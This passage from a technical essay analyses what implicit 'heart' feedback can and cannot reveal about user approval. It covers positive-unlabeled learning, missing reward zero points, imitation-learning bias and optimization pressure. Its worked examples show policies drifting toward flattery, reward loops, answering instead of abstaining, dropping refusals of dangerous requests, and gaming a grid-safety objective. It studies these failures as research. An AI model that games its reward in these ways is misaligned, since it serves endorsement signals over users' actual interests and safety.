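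A useful clarifying question has a different problem, which is that its benefit comes in a later message. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table on Friday, and the assistant isn't sure which Friday. If it asks, users approve of 90% of the resulting bookings. If it guesses, they approve of 50%. Users put hearts on 4% of the bookings they approve of and never on a question. The endorsement rate is therefore 2% for a guess and zero for a question, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring next message will guess. But the booking that follows a question gets a heart 3.6% of the time, so the company could recover the value of asking by counting hearts over the whole conversation. This works less well for refusals, because a refusal often ends the conversation.

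Some systems don't count silence as a "no". *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from users' reactions and learns nothing from silence. It can ignore silence because complaints, such as "No, that's not what I asked", provide negative examples. With hearts alone, ignoring silence would leave only positive examples, which cannot rule out a reward that gives every reply the same score. When a reaction is unclear, such as "Okay, next question", the labeling guide in *WildReward* (2026) allows the labeler to judge the quality of the assistant's reply directly. That judgment can distinguish a dull reply from a dangerous one, but it comes from the labeler instead of the user.

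### Endorsed behaviour

Endorsement rates depend on both how much users approve of a reply and how likely they are to express that approval. If praising the user's question doubles the rate, users may like the reply more, or they may just feel they should respond to praise.

In Weng and Engelhard's medical simulations, all the methods improved when the patients most likely to have the condition were also the quickest to get a diagnosis. Most methods did worse when those patients were the slowest to get one, because the clearest positive cases were missing from the labeled data. Correct refusals probably resemble the second situation.

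When two features of the replies always occur together, their effects on endorsement also can't be separated. Suppose the assistant has praised the user whenever its answer was correct and never otherwise. The log then contains only the first two kinds of reply in this table, and at least three explanations fit their endorsement rates.

| Reply | In the log | If correctness attracts hearts | If praise attracts hearts | If both do equally |
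|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with praise | yes | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong, without praise | yes | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Correct, without praise | no | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Wrong, with praise | no | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |

The explanations differ only in what they predict for the untried combinations. If the assistant tried them, the company could find out which feature leads users to give hearts. It still would not know whether praise changes users' opinion of a reply or only their likelihood of giving it a heart.

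Logs rarely contain every combination of features, and a feature that often accompanies hearts may not cause them. *The Language of Approval* (2025) notes that researchers lack a causal understanding of what leads Reddit readers to give posts upvotes and awards, even though earlier studies found that people who receive this feedback go on to write posts that attract more of it.

### Strength of approval

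Even if we knew p(x) for every reply, we would know only how many people approve of each reply, not how much it matters to them. A heart for a corrected comma is recorded the same way as a heart for a warning about a dangerous drug combination.

Comparisons have a similar weakness. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always select the best available model. In their example, model A fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B does better on two other prompts by 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more valuable overall.

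This seems to conflict with the finding that noisy comparisons reveal how much better one attempt is than another, but that finding assumes that annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. Whitfill and Slocum argue that mistakes depend on how visible the difference is. Nearly everyone would choose a reply without an obvious spelling error over one with it, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two improvements would appear equally important. They propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better reply. They collected such answers for more than 25,000 pairs, and annotators reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the answers predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the comparisons alone.

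Hearts may contain some information about how strongly users approve, because delighted users probably tap more readily than satisfied ones. If so, the endorsement rate depends on how many people approve, how strongly they feel and how willing they are to react. It contains no information about the strength of disapproval, since a mildly annoyed user and a seriously harmed one both stay silent.

This makes a rare serious harm almost undetectable. Suppose the assistant recommends a home remedy that poisons one person in 10,000 and helps the rest. If each person it helps gains 1 unit and each person it poisons loses 100,000, the average value of the advice is about −9. But if 4% of the people it helps tap the heart and none of the people it poisons do, the poisonings lower the endorsement rate only from 4% to 3.9996%. The company would have to show the advice about ten billion times to detect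 that drop. Even then it might see no change, because people can tap the heart before they try the remedy.

### Disagreement among people

Whitfill and Slocum avoid the question of whose preferences count by assuming that the goal is to satisfy the model's developer. Hearts, by contrast, can come from many people, most of whom may never give one.

Suppose 10% of users have a 40% chance of putting a heart on any reply they like, and the other 90%, whose tastes differ from theirs, never use the button.

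| | Flattery | Blunt correction |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 10% who give hearts | 80% | 40% |
| Approval among the other 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Approval among all users | 35% | 67% |
| Endorsement rate | 3.2% | 1.6% |

Flattery gets twice as many hearts, although only about half as many people approve of it. No user in this example is more willing to react to one kind of reply than another, but SCAR still fails once the company pools the data, because the propensity is 9.1% for flattery and 2.4% for blunt corrections. If the company knew which user received each reply, it could tell who gives hearts, but not what the 90% who don't give them think.

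The final table assumes that data is unlimited, that people endorse only what they approve of, that c is unknown but above zero, and that nothing else links one kind of behaviour to another.

| | No further assumption | Under SAR | Under SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried behaviour | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unendorsed behaviour | Nothing, since p(x) can be anything from 0 to 1 | The same, unless every approved behaviour has a propensity above zero; then p(x) = 0 | p(x) = 0, but not how bad the behaviour is |
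| Endorsed behaviour | p(x) is at least q(x) | The same, unless the propensities are known; then p(x) exactly | The ranking by p(x), and how many times larger one p(x) is than another |
| Strength of approval | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Views of people who never endorse | Nothing | Nothing | SCAR rules such people out if it holds for each person |

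## The missing zero point in tasks with many steps

Under SCAR, endorsement rates show which reply users are most likely to approve of. That is enough to choose a single reply, but not if the policy also influences how many steps there will be. The policy then has to compare a long run of moderate steps with a short run of good ones, and which run is better depends on which steps count as gains and which as losses.

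Warm replies got hearts 4.8% of the time. Suppose the company values an approved reply at 1 and a disapproved one at −1, so a reply with approval probability p(x) is worth 2p(x) − 1 on average. If users approve of every warm reply, each additional one adds 1 to the total. If they approve of only 40%, each additional one lowers the total by 0.2. The logged heart rate is consistent with both cases. To turn the endorsement rate into a reward with the right zero point, the company would have to subtract c/2, where c is the probability that a user who approves leaves a heart. That is 2.4 percentage points in the first case and 6 in the second. The raw endorsement rate is never negative, so an extra message can never lower the total.

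### What a constant changes

If every attempt at a task takes the same number of steps, adding a constant to each step's reward changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If attempts differ in length, the constant adds up over more steps in longer attempts, so a positive constant favours long attempts and a negative one favours short attempts.

For example, suppose an agent can either walk in a loop forever for a reward of 0.1 per step, or finish the task in one step for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the agent never finishes. If we subtract 0.1 from the reward for every step, the loop is worth 0 and finishing is worth 0.9, so the agent finishes immediately.

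| | Loop forever | Finish now |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 less per step until the task ends | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 less per step, including after the end | 0 | −9 |

Finishing is now the better choice, and any subtraction above about 0.09 has the same effect. The last row shows why. An agent that has finished effectively receives a reward of zero at every later step. If the subtraction continued after the end, the loop would keep its lead of 9, and subtracting the constant would be a harmless case of potential shaping. So the missing information is how each step compares with having stopped.

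Comparisons can also leave the zero point unknown. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers annotators who choose between short segments of behaviour by their total reward. If the segments are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. The paper reports that this problem arose dramatically in its experiments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating a finished task as one that continues forever with zero reward, and including those later steps in the data. An annotator who prefers a finished attempt to one that is still looping then provides evidence about the constant. Hearts can't provide this evidence, because users don't rate the steps after a conversation ends.

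### People who reward every good step

Adding a way to express disapproval does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles, using both rewards and punishments. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner, and the other four tiles were a garden the dogs had to avoid.

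In one experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs make a single move, which together covered every possible move. They responded to each move on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing (0) and praise to treats (+1). Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback for a loop that followed the path for three steps and returned to the start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that maximized reward could keep repeating this loop without entering the house. Most participants also thought a dog would rather receive two scoldings and four praises than no feedback, so they did not believe that the scoldings cancelled the praise.

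In another experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, behaved perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The average total for the loop was still +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

In a longer 2019 article, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues repeated the scripted training with 41 people and seven perfect days before the loop. The average fell to +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People do reduce their rewards as a learner improves, but slowly, and these participants still rewarded correct steps along the path.

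The article also reports three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner responded to the feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximized reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which moves the trainer considered correct. People taught all six to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting these two to enter the house. The reward maximizers often stayed on the path and collected praise, and trainers praised them no less for steps along the path than they praised the other learners. The task was teachable, since simulated trainers who rewarded only reaching the house and punished wrong moves succeeded with every algorithm.

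Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. A trainer who praises a step means that it was correct, and expects the learner to work out the intended task. The type of feedback made little difference. When the scale ran from shocks to biscuits, 36 of 40 people created a loop with a positive total, compared with 35 of 40 when it contained only scolding and praise. But simple signalling does not explain all the results. In the experiment with single moves, 16 of the 39 people rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by walking back and forth.

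Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. Some trainers also use silence to convey a message, so Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that account for each trainer's strategy. Coding silence as zero may therefore be wrong even when the trainer is paying full attention.

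If hearts work like praise in these experiments, anyone who adds them up over a conversation misinterprets them, even if every heart is sincere. The error is larger when there is no negative signal. Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for each of the three correct steps and for leaving the garden, and −0.5 for each of the two steps onto garden tiles. The loop earns 1.0. Without the punishments, it earns 2.0, and no loop can have a negative total.

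Knox and Stone had already met this problem when training agents with human rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they called it "positive circuits" and traced it to the combination of people's tendency to give positive rewards and agents that give weight to distant rewards. Discounting future rewards more heavily helps. In the example above, the loop is worth less than 1 if the discount factor is below 0.9. But a reward 20 steps away then loses at least 88% of its value, so the agent may ignore a goal that takes many steps to reach. An assistant that considers only the next reply would not ask a useful clarifying question, and might end conversations early if farewells attract the most hearts. A time limit doesn't remove the incentive either. Ho and colleagues note that an agent can go round the loop first and finish just before time runs out.

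Positive rewards can cause trouble even in tasks that never end, where adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, found this when the agent's learning updates focused on its immediate surroundings. This is probably because an agent that has collected rewards in one place has little reason to explore if it assumes rewards are zero everywhere else.

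### Survival and termination in imitation learning

A learned reward can have the wrong zero point even when no one gives step-by-step feedback. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent receives a higher reward for steps that look more like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, common rewards include −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both increase with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order.

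Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the sign of the reward can matter more than anything the discriminator learns. The algorithms they examined gave zero reward after an attempt ended, so an always-positive reward encouraged the agent to keep going and an always-negative one encouraged it to stop.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator for these routes gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. With base-10 logarithms, the always-positive rewards are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour. The discriminator correctly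 classifies the step back as non-expert, but the lowest reward it can give is zero, and stepping back lets the agent collect the reward for the step from 1 to 2 again.

The bias can also help. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns a bonus for staying upright. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that always returned 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step until the attempt ended. From this constant alone, the agent learned not to fall. It reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

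AIRL, another imitation method, uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, but this does not fix the zero point either. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent's clumsy steps from the expert's and gives them negative rewards, so the agent often learns to end the attempt instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by adding a "finished" state to the data and learning a reward for it. If experts finish and the agent keeps looping, the discriminator associates the finished state with experts, so finishing earns a reward. If experts keep hopping and the agent falls, finishing earns a penalty. This works because demonstrations show when experts stop. A log of hearts may show when conversations ended, but not whether users wanted them to end.

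This problem still arises in robotics. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improved a large pretrained robot model with a reward learned from demonstrations. They warn that agents with positive rewards may "stay alive" and never complete a task, so they subtract the highest reward found in the demonstrations and clip the result to make the reward negative at every step. Their full method raised success on a threading task from 14% to 92%. The engineers choose the zero point using their knowledge of the task. Negative rewards suit tasks that a robot should finish quickly, but they could encourage a robot that must stay upright to fall over.

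*Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds a related error in agents that learn to reach goals and receive only a signal that they have failed. A standard method overestimates the value of risky behaviour because it does not account for the futures that failure cuts off. Suppose a risky route reaches the goal in 90% of the attempts the agent survives, but the agent survives only half of them. The route's success rate is 45%, which is worse than a safe route that succeeds 60% of the time. The relative frequency of the outcomes an agent observes is therefore not enough to choose a route, just as a ranking of steps is not enough to decide when to stop. The paper's correction takes the chance of survival into account, both when estimating values and when training the policy.

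### Abstaining and combining objectives

The zero point matters even in a single step if an assistant may abstain, for example by passing a question to a human. If abstaining never gets a heart, its learned reward is zero. Any answer that sometimes gets a heart scores higher, so the assistant will always answer.

The company needs to know c to decide when the assistant should abstain. Suppose an answer has an endorsement rate of 4%, and abstaining is worth zero on a scale from −1 to 1. If c is 5%, users approve of the answer 80% of the time, and it is worth 0.6. If c is 10%, they approve 40% of the time, and it is worth −0.2, so the assistant should abstain. Setting the average score to zero instead can make the assistant withhold answers that most users like. For example, if users approved of half the answers 95% of the time and the other half 85% of the time, the second half would get negative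 scores.

Emergency stops give an agent negative rewards but no positive ones. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, consider an agent that receives −1 when a supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise. In their example, the supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground. Landing safely and never approaching the ground both avoid a stop, so both earn 0, and an existing method learned to stay in the air. Pronovost and colleagues add a second objective, staying close to an earlier policy that encodes some knowledge of the task. They prove that this cannot make interventions more frequent than under the earlier policy. If the second objective instead rewards random variety in the agent's actions, giving it too much weight can make interventions more frequent.

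Weights are also hard to choose when the learned reward has an arbitrary zero point. Suppose a robot gets 1 from a sensor for finishing, plus a learned reward, multiplied by a weight w, of 0.1 for each smooth movement and 0 for each jerky one. At a discount factor of 0.99, looping smoothly forever is worth 10w, and finishing in one smooth step is worth 1 + 0.1w, so the robot loops if w is above about 0.1. If the learned reward were instead 0 for smooth movements and −0.1 for jerky ones, the smooth loop would be worth 0 and finishing would be better at any weight. Both versions rank movements the same way and have the same difference in reward between smooth and jerky ones.

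With hearts, the scale is unknown too. Suppose looking up a fact raises approval of an answer from 60% to 80%, and the company sets a penalty of 0.05 per lookup. The gain in approval is 0.20, which exceeds the penalty, so the lookup is worthwhile. But if c is 5%, the endorsement rate rises by only 0.01, and an assistant that maximizes endorsements minus penalties will skip the lookup. If c is 50%, the rate rises by 0.10 and the assistant will look up the fact. The company could correct the balance by dividing the learned reward by c, if it knew c.

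## Whether optimization must exploit what the data leave open

The worry that a policy will exploit an underdetermined reward rests on four premises:

1. The data leave the reward for some behaviour undetermined.
2. The learned reward for some of this behaviour is higher than for the best behaviour that the data do support.
3. The policy can reach this behaviour.
4. The behaviour is worse than its learned reward suggests.

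Training would then move the policy towards the behaviour and do harm. Endorsements satisfy the first premise almost everywhere, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone. For example, when labels are selected completely at random (SCAR) and the policy chooses from a fixed menu of single replies, the top-ranked reply is still the right one even though the class prior is unknown.

The last premise also needs strengthening, because an overestimated reward does harm only if it makes the policy behave worse than it otherwise would have. Suppose a reply has a learned reward of 0.9 and a true value of 0.7. Choosing it does no harm if the best alternative is worth 0.6.

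*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a general result from Skalse and others (2022) on when two rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Apart from trivial cases, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. Under SCAR, hearts and approval meet this condition for single replies. If propensity varies enough to change the order, some change of policy brings more hearts and less approval. Whether training makes that change depends on how the learner fills in what the data leave open and on which policies training can reach.

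### How the learner treats silence

Suppose a company trains a reward model to output 1 for every reply that received a heart and ignores the replies that received none. A model that outputs 1 for everything fits these data perfectly. Optimizing this constant reward would not change the policy, but a trained model's output is never exactly constant. If it scores a correct answer 0.998 and a command that deletes the user's files 0.999, a policy that maximizes the score without restraint recommends the command.

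The company could also skip the reward and train the assistant to imitate the replies that got hearts. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of farewells and factual answers, and 4% of the farewells and 2% of the answers got hearts. Farewells then make up two-thirds of the replies with hearts, and two-thirds of what the new assistant writes. If users keep reacting the same way and the company repeats the procedure, the ratio of farewells to answers doubles each time. After three rounds, 89% of the replies are farewells. Imitation mostly keeps the assistant away from untried behaviour, but it still shifts the assistant toward the replies people are most willing to endorse.

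The more common choice is to code silence as 0. The score for a logged reply then approaches its endorsement rate, which is never higher than its probability of approval. So with unlimited data the learner does not overestimate approval for any logged reply, and the last premise, read literally, is false. The policy can still choose badly because the learner underestimates some replies more than others. In the earlier example, the correct answer scores 0.009 instead of 0.9, and the compliment scores 0.02 instead of 0.5.

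| | Silence ignored | Silence coded as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Untried behaviour | Depends on the model; 1 fits perfectly | Depends on the model |
| Unendorsed behaviour | Depends on the model; 1 fits perfectly | 0, the lowest possible score |
| Endorsed behaviour | 1 for every kind | q(x), which is at most p(x) |

Coding silence as 0 probably also lowers the scores of untried replies. When one message in a thousand gets a heart, the average label is 0.001, and a model that falls back on the average for unfamiliar replies scores them near zero. But not all models do this. The straight line fitted to replies of 100 to 300 words predicted more hearts for a 1,000-word reply than for any reply in the log.

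PU methods that divide the score by an estimate of c change its scale but not the order of the replies. They can correct the zero point but not a preference for replies with high propensity.

### Untried behaviour and the selection of overestimates

A learner's errors about untried replies can cause trouble even when they go in both directions, because optimization favors the replies with the highest scores. If 100 replies all have a true value of 0 and their scores contain independent errors from a standard normal distribution, the highest score averages about 2.5. With 1,000 replies it averages about 3.2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where managers choose the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed.

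The disappointment in this example does no harm, because all the replies are equally good. To see how harm can arise, suppose the assistant can choose between a well-tested reply, with a true value of 1 and a score of exactly 1, and untried replies, each with a true value of −1 and a score equal to that value plus a standard normal error. An untried reply then outscores the well-tested one if its error is above 2.

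| Number of untried replies | Average of their highest score | Chance that one of them wins | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 21% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 90% | −0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | almost 100% | −1.00 |

The learner's errors average zero and are no larger in the last row than in the first. Widening the search is enough to turn a mostly good policy into a bad one.

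The result depends on the untried replies being bad and on the learner being less certain about them. Suppose instead that the true values of 100 replies also follow a standard normal distribution, and that each score has an independent error with the same distribution. The highest score then averages 3.5, and the true value of that reply averages 1.8. The score is far too high, but the reply is still much better than a typical one, which is worth 0. In the simulations that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007, the disappointment also shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move apart.

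A neural reward model's errors are correlated across similar replies. A thousand paraphrases of one reply will get similar scores, so they offer far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a large error. But if the model overrates one paraphrase, it probably overrates them all, and the policy can then reach the error by producing any of them.

Selection also affects replies that the assistant has tried only a few times. Suppose it has shown 1,000 replies ten times each, and users put hearts on 1% of showings. About 96 of the replies will have at least one heart, which gives them an observed rate of 10% or more. A policy that maximizes the observed rate will choose these replies over one with a rate of 3% over a million showings. More data removes this error, but not errors about untried replies or errors that come from propensity.

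### What the policy can reach

When companies train a language model on a learned reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. The standard penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] over the replies that the new policy π gives. If training finds the exact maximum of the average reward minus 1/λ times this penalty, the new policy is

π_λ(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(λr(x)),

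where r(x) is the learned reward and λ measures the optimization pressure. Each reply's old probability grows or shrinks according to its score.

A reply that the starting policy never gives has zero probability at every λ. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that even unlimited pressure leads only to the highest-scoring reply among those the starting model can produce. That protection is weak for a language model, which gives almost any string of words some probability. A reply may also be missing from the log but common under π₀ if an older version of the assistant produced the log.

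The policy is slower to adopt a reply that starts with low probability. If a reply starts at one in a million and scores 1 point above everything else, λ must reach 13.8 before the policy gives it half the time. In practice, training also has to sample the reply before it can reinforce it, and there is a 90% chance that this reply never appears in 100,000 samples from the starting policy.

A reward can be accurate on average and still fail once the optimization pressure λ is high enough. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which good outputs are worth 0, bad ones are worth −1, and an automated judge wrongly gives the bad ones a positive score. If that score is 1 and one output in a thousand is bad before optimization, the judge's average squared error is only 0.004. But at λ = 5, 13% of the policy's outputs are bad, and at λ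 = 10, 96% are. The average true value falls from −0.001 before optimization to −0.96 at λ = 10.

Their general theorem separates the two causes. It compares the trained policy with one trained directly on the true reward, counting the KL penalty in both cases. The shortfall is at most

(λ/2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error.

Here the variance is taken over the outputs on which people check the reward. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under the policies that training might produce and its probability among the checked outputs. In the example, the policy at λ = 10 produces bad outputs 957 times as often as the starting policy does, so checking ordinary outputs provides little information about it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar bound and has to assume that the policy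 does nothing entirely absent from the reward model's training data, so such bounds give no guarantee for untried behaviour.

These theorems assume that more labels will reduce the reward error, but hearts are poor labels for this purpose. Suppose the model predicts a 2% endorsement rate for a kind of reply. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the company would need to show such replies about 150 times without receiving a heart. Even then, it would have corrected only its estimate of q(x), and the gap between q(x) and p(x) would remain.

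Aouad and colleagues put a limit on what optimization can gain. In their model, the true values of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the learner sees M comparisons between pairs of replies. If every reply suits every prompt, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2M)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence. With 1,000 comparisons and no limit on K, the ceiling is 3.9σ, and with a million it is 5.4σ. In their experiments, a large reward model stood in for human judges and smaller models learned from its choices. A formula of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

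The proof relies on comparisons between some replies containing no information about the others. In this model, a policy that moves to untried replies therefore loses its gains and ends up, on average, where it started. For the policy to end up worse, untried behaviour must be worse than what the starting policy usually does. That is plausible for an assistant that already gives mostly sensible replies, since most strings of words are not sensible. It's less plausible for a robot that starts with random movements.

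### The covariance formula

For behaviour that the starting policy already produces, we can calculate how optimization changes it. Let g(x) be any feature of a reply, such as its length, or 1 for a farewell and 0 for anything else. Its average under π_λ is

E_λ[g] = Σ g(x)π₀(x)exp(λr(x)) / Σ π₀(x)exp(λr(x)).

Differentiating with respect to λ by the quotient rule gives

dE_λ[g]/dλ = E_λ[gr] − E_λ[g]E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(g, r).

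So a small increase in pressure raises the average of a feature if the feature and the learned reward are positively correlated among the policy's current replies. For the share of one kind of reply, the formula becomes

dπ_λ(x)/dλ = π_λ(x)(r(x) − E_λ[r]).

A kind of reply becomes more common as long as its score is above the current average.

Suppose half of an assistant's answers are wrong, 49% are correct and 1% are flattery. Users approve of 20% of the wrong answers, 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the flattery. They endorse 5% of the wrong or correct answers they approve of, and 20% of the flattery they approve of. Overall, they therefore endorse 1% of wrong answers, 4% of correct ones and 6% of flattery. The table shows what happens when the company trains on these rates, with r measured in hearts per 100 replies.

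| Pressure, λ | Wrong | Correct | Flattery | Hearts per 100 replies | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 4% | 83% | 13% | 4.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 47% | 53% | 5.0 | 54% |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 6.0 | 31% |

At first, correct answers score above the average of 2.5 and replace wrong ones, and approval rises with the number of hearts. Once the average passes 4, near λ = 0.86, correct answers score below it and start to decline. Approval peaks near λ = 0.91. Flattery grows throughout, but it starts from such a small share that it has little effect until then.

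Applied to the learned reward r, the formula gives the variance of r, which is never negative, so the learned reward rises until all the remaining replies have the same score. Adding a constant to r changes nothing, so the missing zero point does no harm when the policy only chooses one reply. Approval must rise at first if it is positively correlated with hearts under the starting policy, so a little optimization helps in that case even though the reward is wrong and the data cannot fix it.

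The formula cannot predict the effect of strong optimization pressure from the starting correlation, since the covariance changes as optimization proceeds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives another example, with three outputs whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and whose learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output has the highest reward, but if it is rare at the start, reward and acceptability are positively correlated. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same sequence in language models: early in training a high learned reward accompanies real quality, and later superficial features dominate the score.

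The formula also does not distinguish features that cause people to give hearts from features that only occur alongside them. If praise and correct answers always occur together, both will become more common, whichever one attracts hearts.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses an exact version that covers the whole change from λ = 0. The change equals the covariance between g and exp(λr) under the starting policy, divided by the average of exp(λr). The exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few rare replies can reverse the direction of the change as λ grows.

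Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction for weak pressure on questions in which the user suggests a false answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more frequent on the questions where the reward favoured it, and less frequent on the others. The reward models had not learned from hearts, but the formula applies to any learned reward.

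### Unendorsed behaviour

If silence counts as 0, unendorsed behaviour always scores below average, so optimization reduces its share from the start. The risk is that the policy loses behaviour that is valuable but unendorsed.

Suppose an assistant refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and otherwise complies. Refusals never get a heart, but 4% of compliant replies do. At λ = 1, the odds of compliance rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so the assistant complies 74% of the time. In the flattery example, the same λ raised approval from 50% to 71%. A company that looked only at overall approval could conclude that it had chosen λ well.

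This can happen even if every score is a perfect estimate of the endorsement rate.

A learner that ignores silence avoids this bias because it has no evidence against refusals. But it also has no evidence against the command that deletes the user's files, so the policy may move towards either.

### When more optimization is bound to do harm

Several theorems give conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward must eventually make things worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a robot whose reward leaves out some of the things a person values. The robot has limited resources, so it can increase one thing only by reducing another. If the robot settles on a final state, everything its reward leaves out is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could reduce those things further to increase its reward.

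One of their examples is a recommendation system with four valuable attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. Suppose the reward counts only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, and the system increases both equally at the expense of the other two attributes.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
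| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End, if nothing can fall below 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| End, if nothing can fall below 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |

The reward is the same in both cases, but optimization does net harm in only one. Under the general theorem, total value ends up below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall low enough and if, roughly, extreme states are either impossible or undesirable.

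A reward learned from hearts leaves out the views of people who never give them and how strongly anyone disapproves. The theorem applies when pleasing the people who give hearts means serving the others less well. Its proof does not cover cases where a clearer answer pleases everyone, because those involve no trade-off.

In tasks with many steps, a small error in the learned reward can keep an agent from reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 and the agent then needs about 100 steps to reach it again, so it earns about 1 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives 5 for each step in the intermediate state, the agent earns more by staying there, and the person gets nothing. People could produce this error by putting hearts on signs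 of progress.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward must contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent to optimize. They assume that most outcomes such an agent could bring about are bad, and that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of another. In one of their examples, an agent that manages the software for an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages, so it loosens the safety thresholds that cause protective shutdowns.

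They prove that a safe reward needs at least D/a bits of information about the true reward, where a is the highest probability with which an agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as the required level of safety rises above what an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary reward. If those two levels are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, a safe reward then needs about 4 billion bits.

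A log in which one message in a thousand gets a heart contains at most 0.011 bits per message, so meeting the theorem's information requirement would take a log of some 350 billion messages. This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting whole groups of outcomes have the same value, and argue that the requirement would remain enormous. People's values are much more regular than independent draws, but how much that lowers the requirement is an open question. The theorem also concerns an agent that optimizes without limit. Marklund and colleagues prove that when an agent optimizes less strongly, some reward with very little information can still improve on the starting point.

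Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty may not limit the damage from errors in the learned reward. They write the learned reward as true value plus error and ask how often extreme errors occur. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as 1/t² does.

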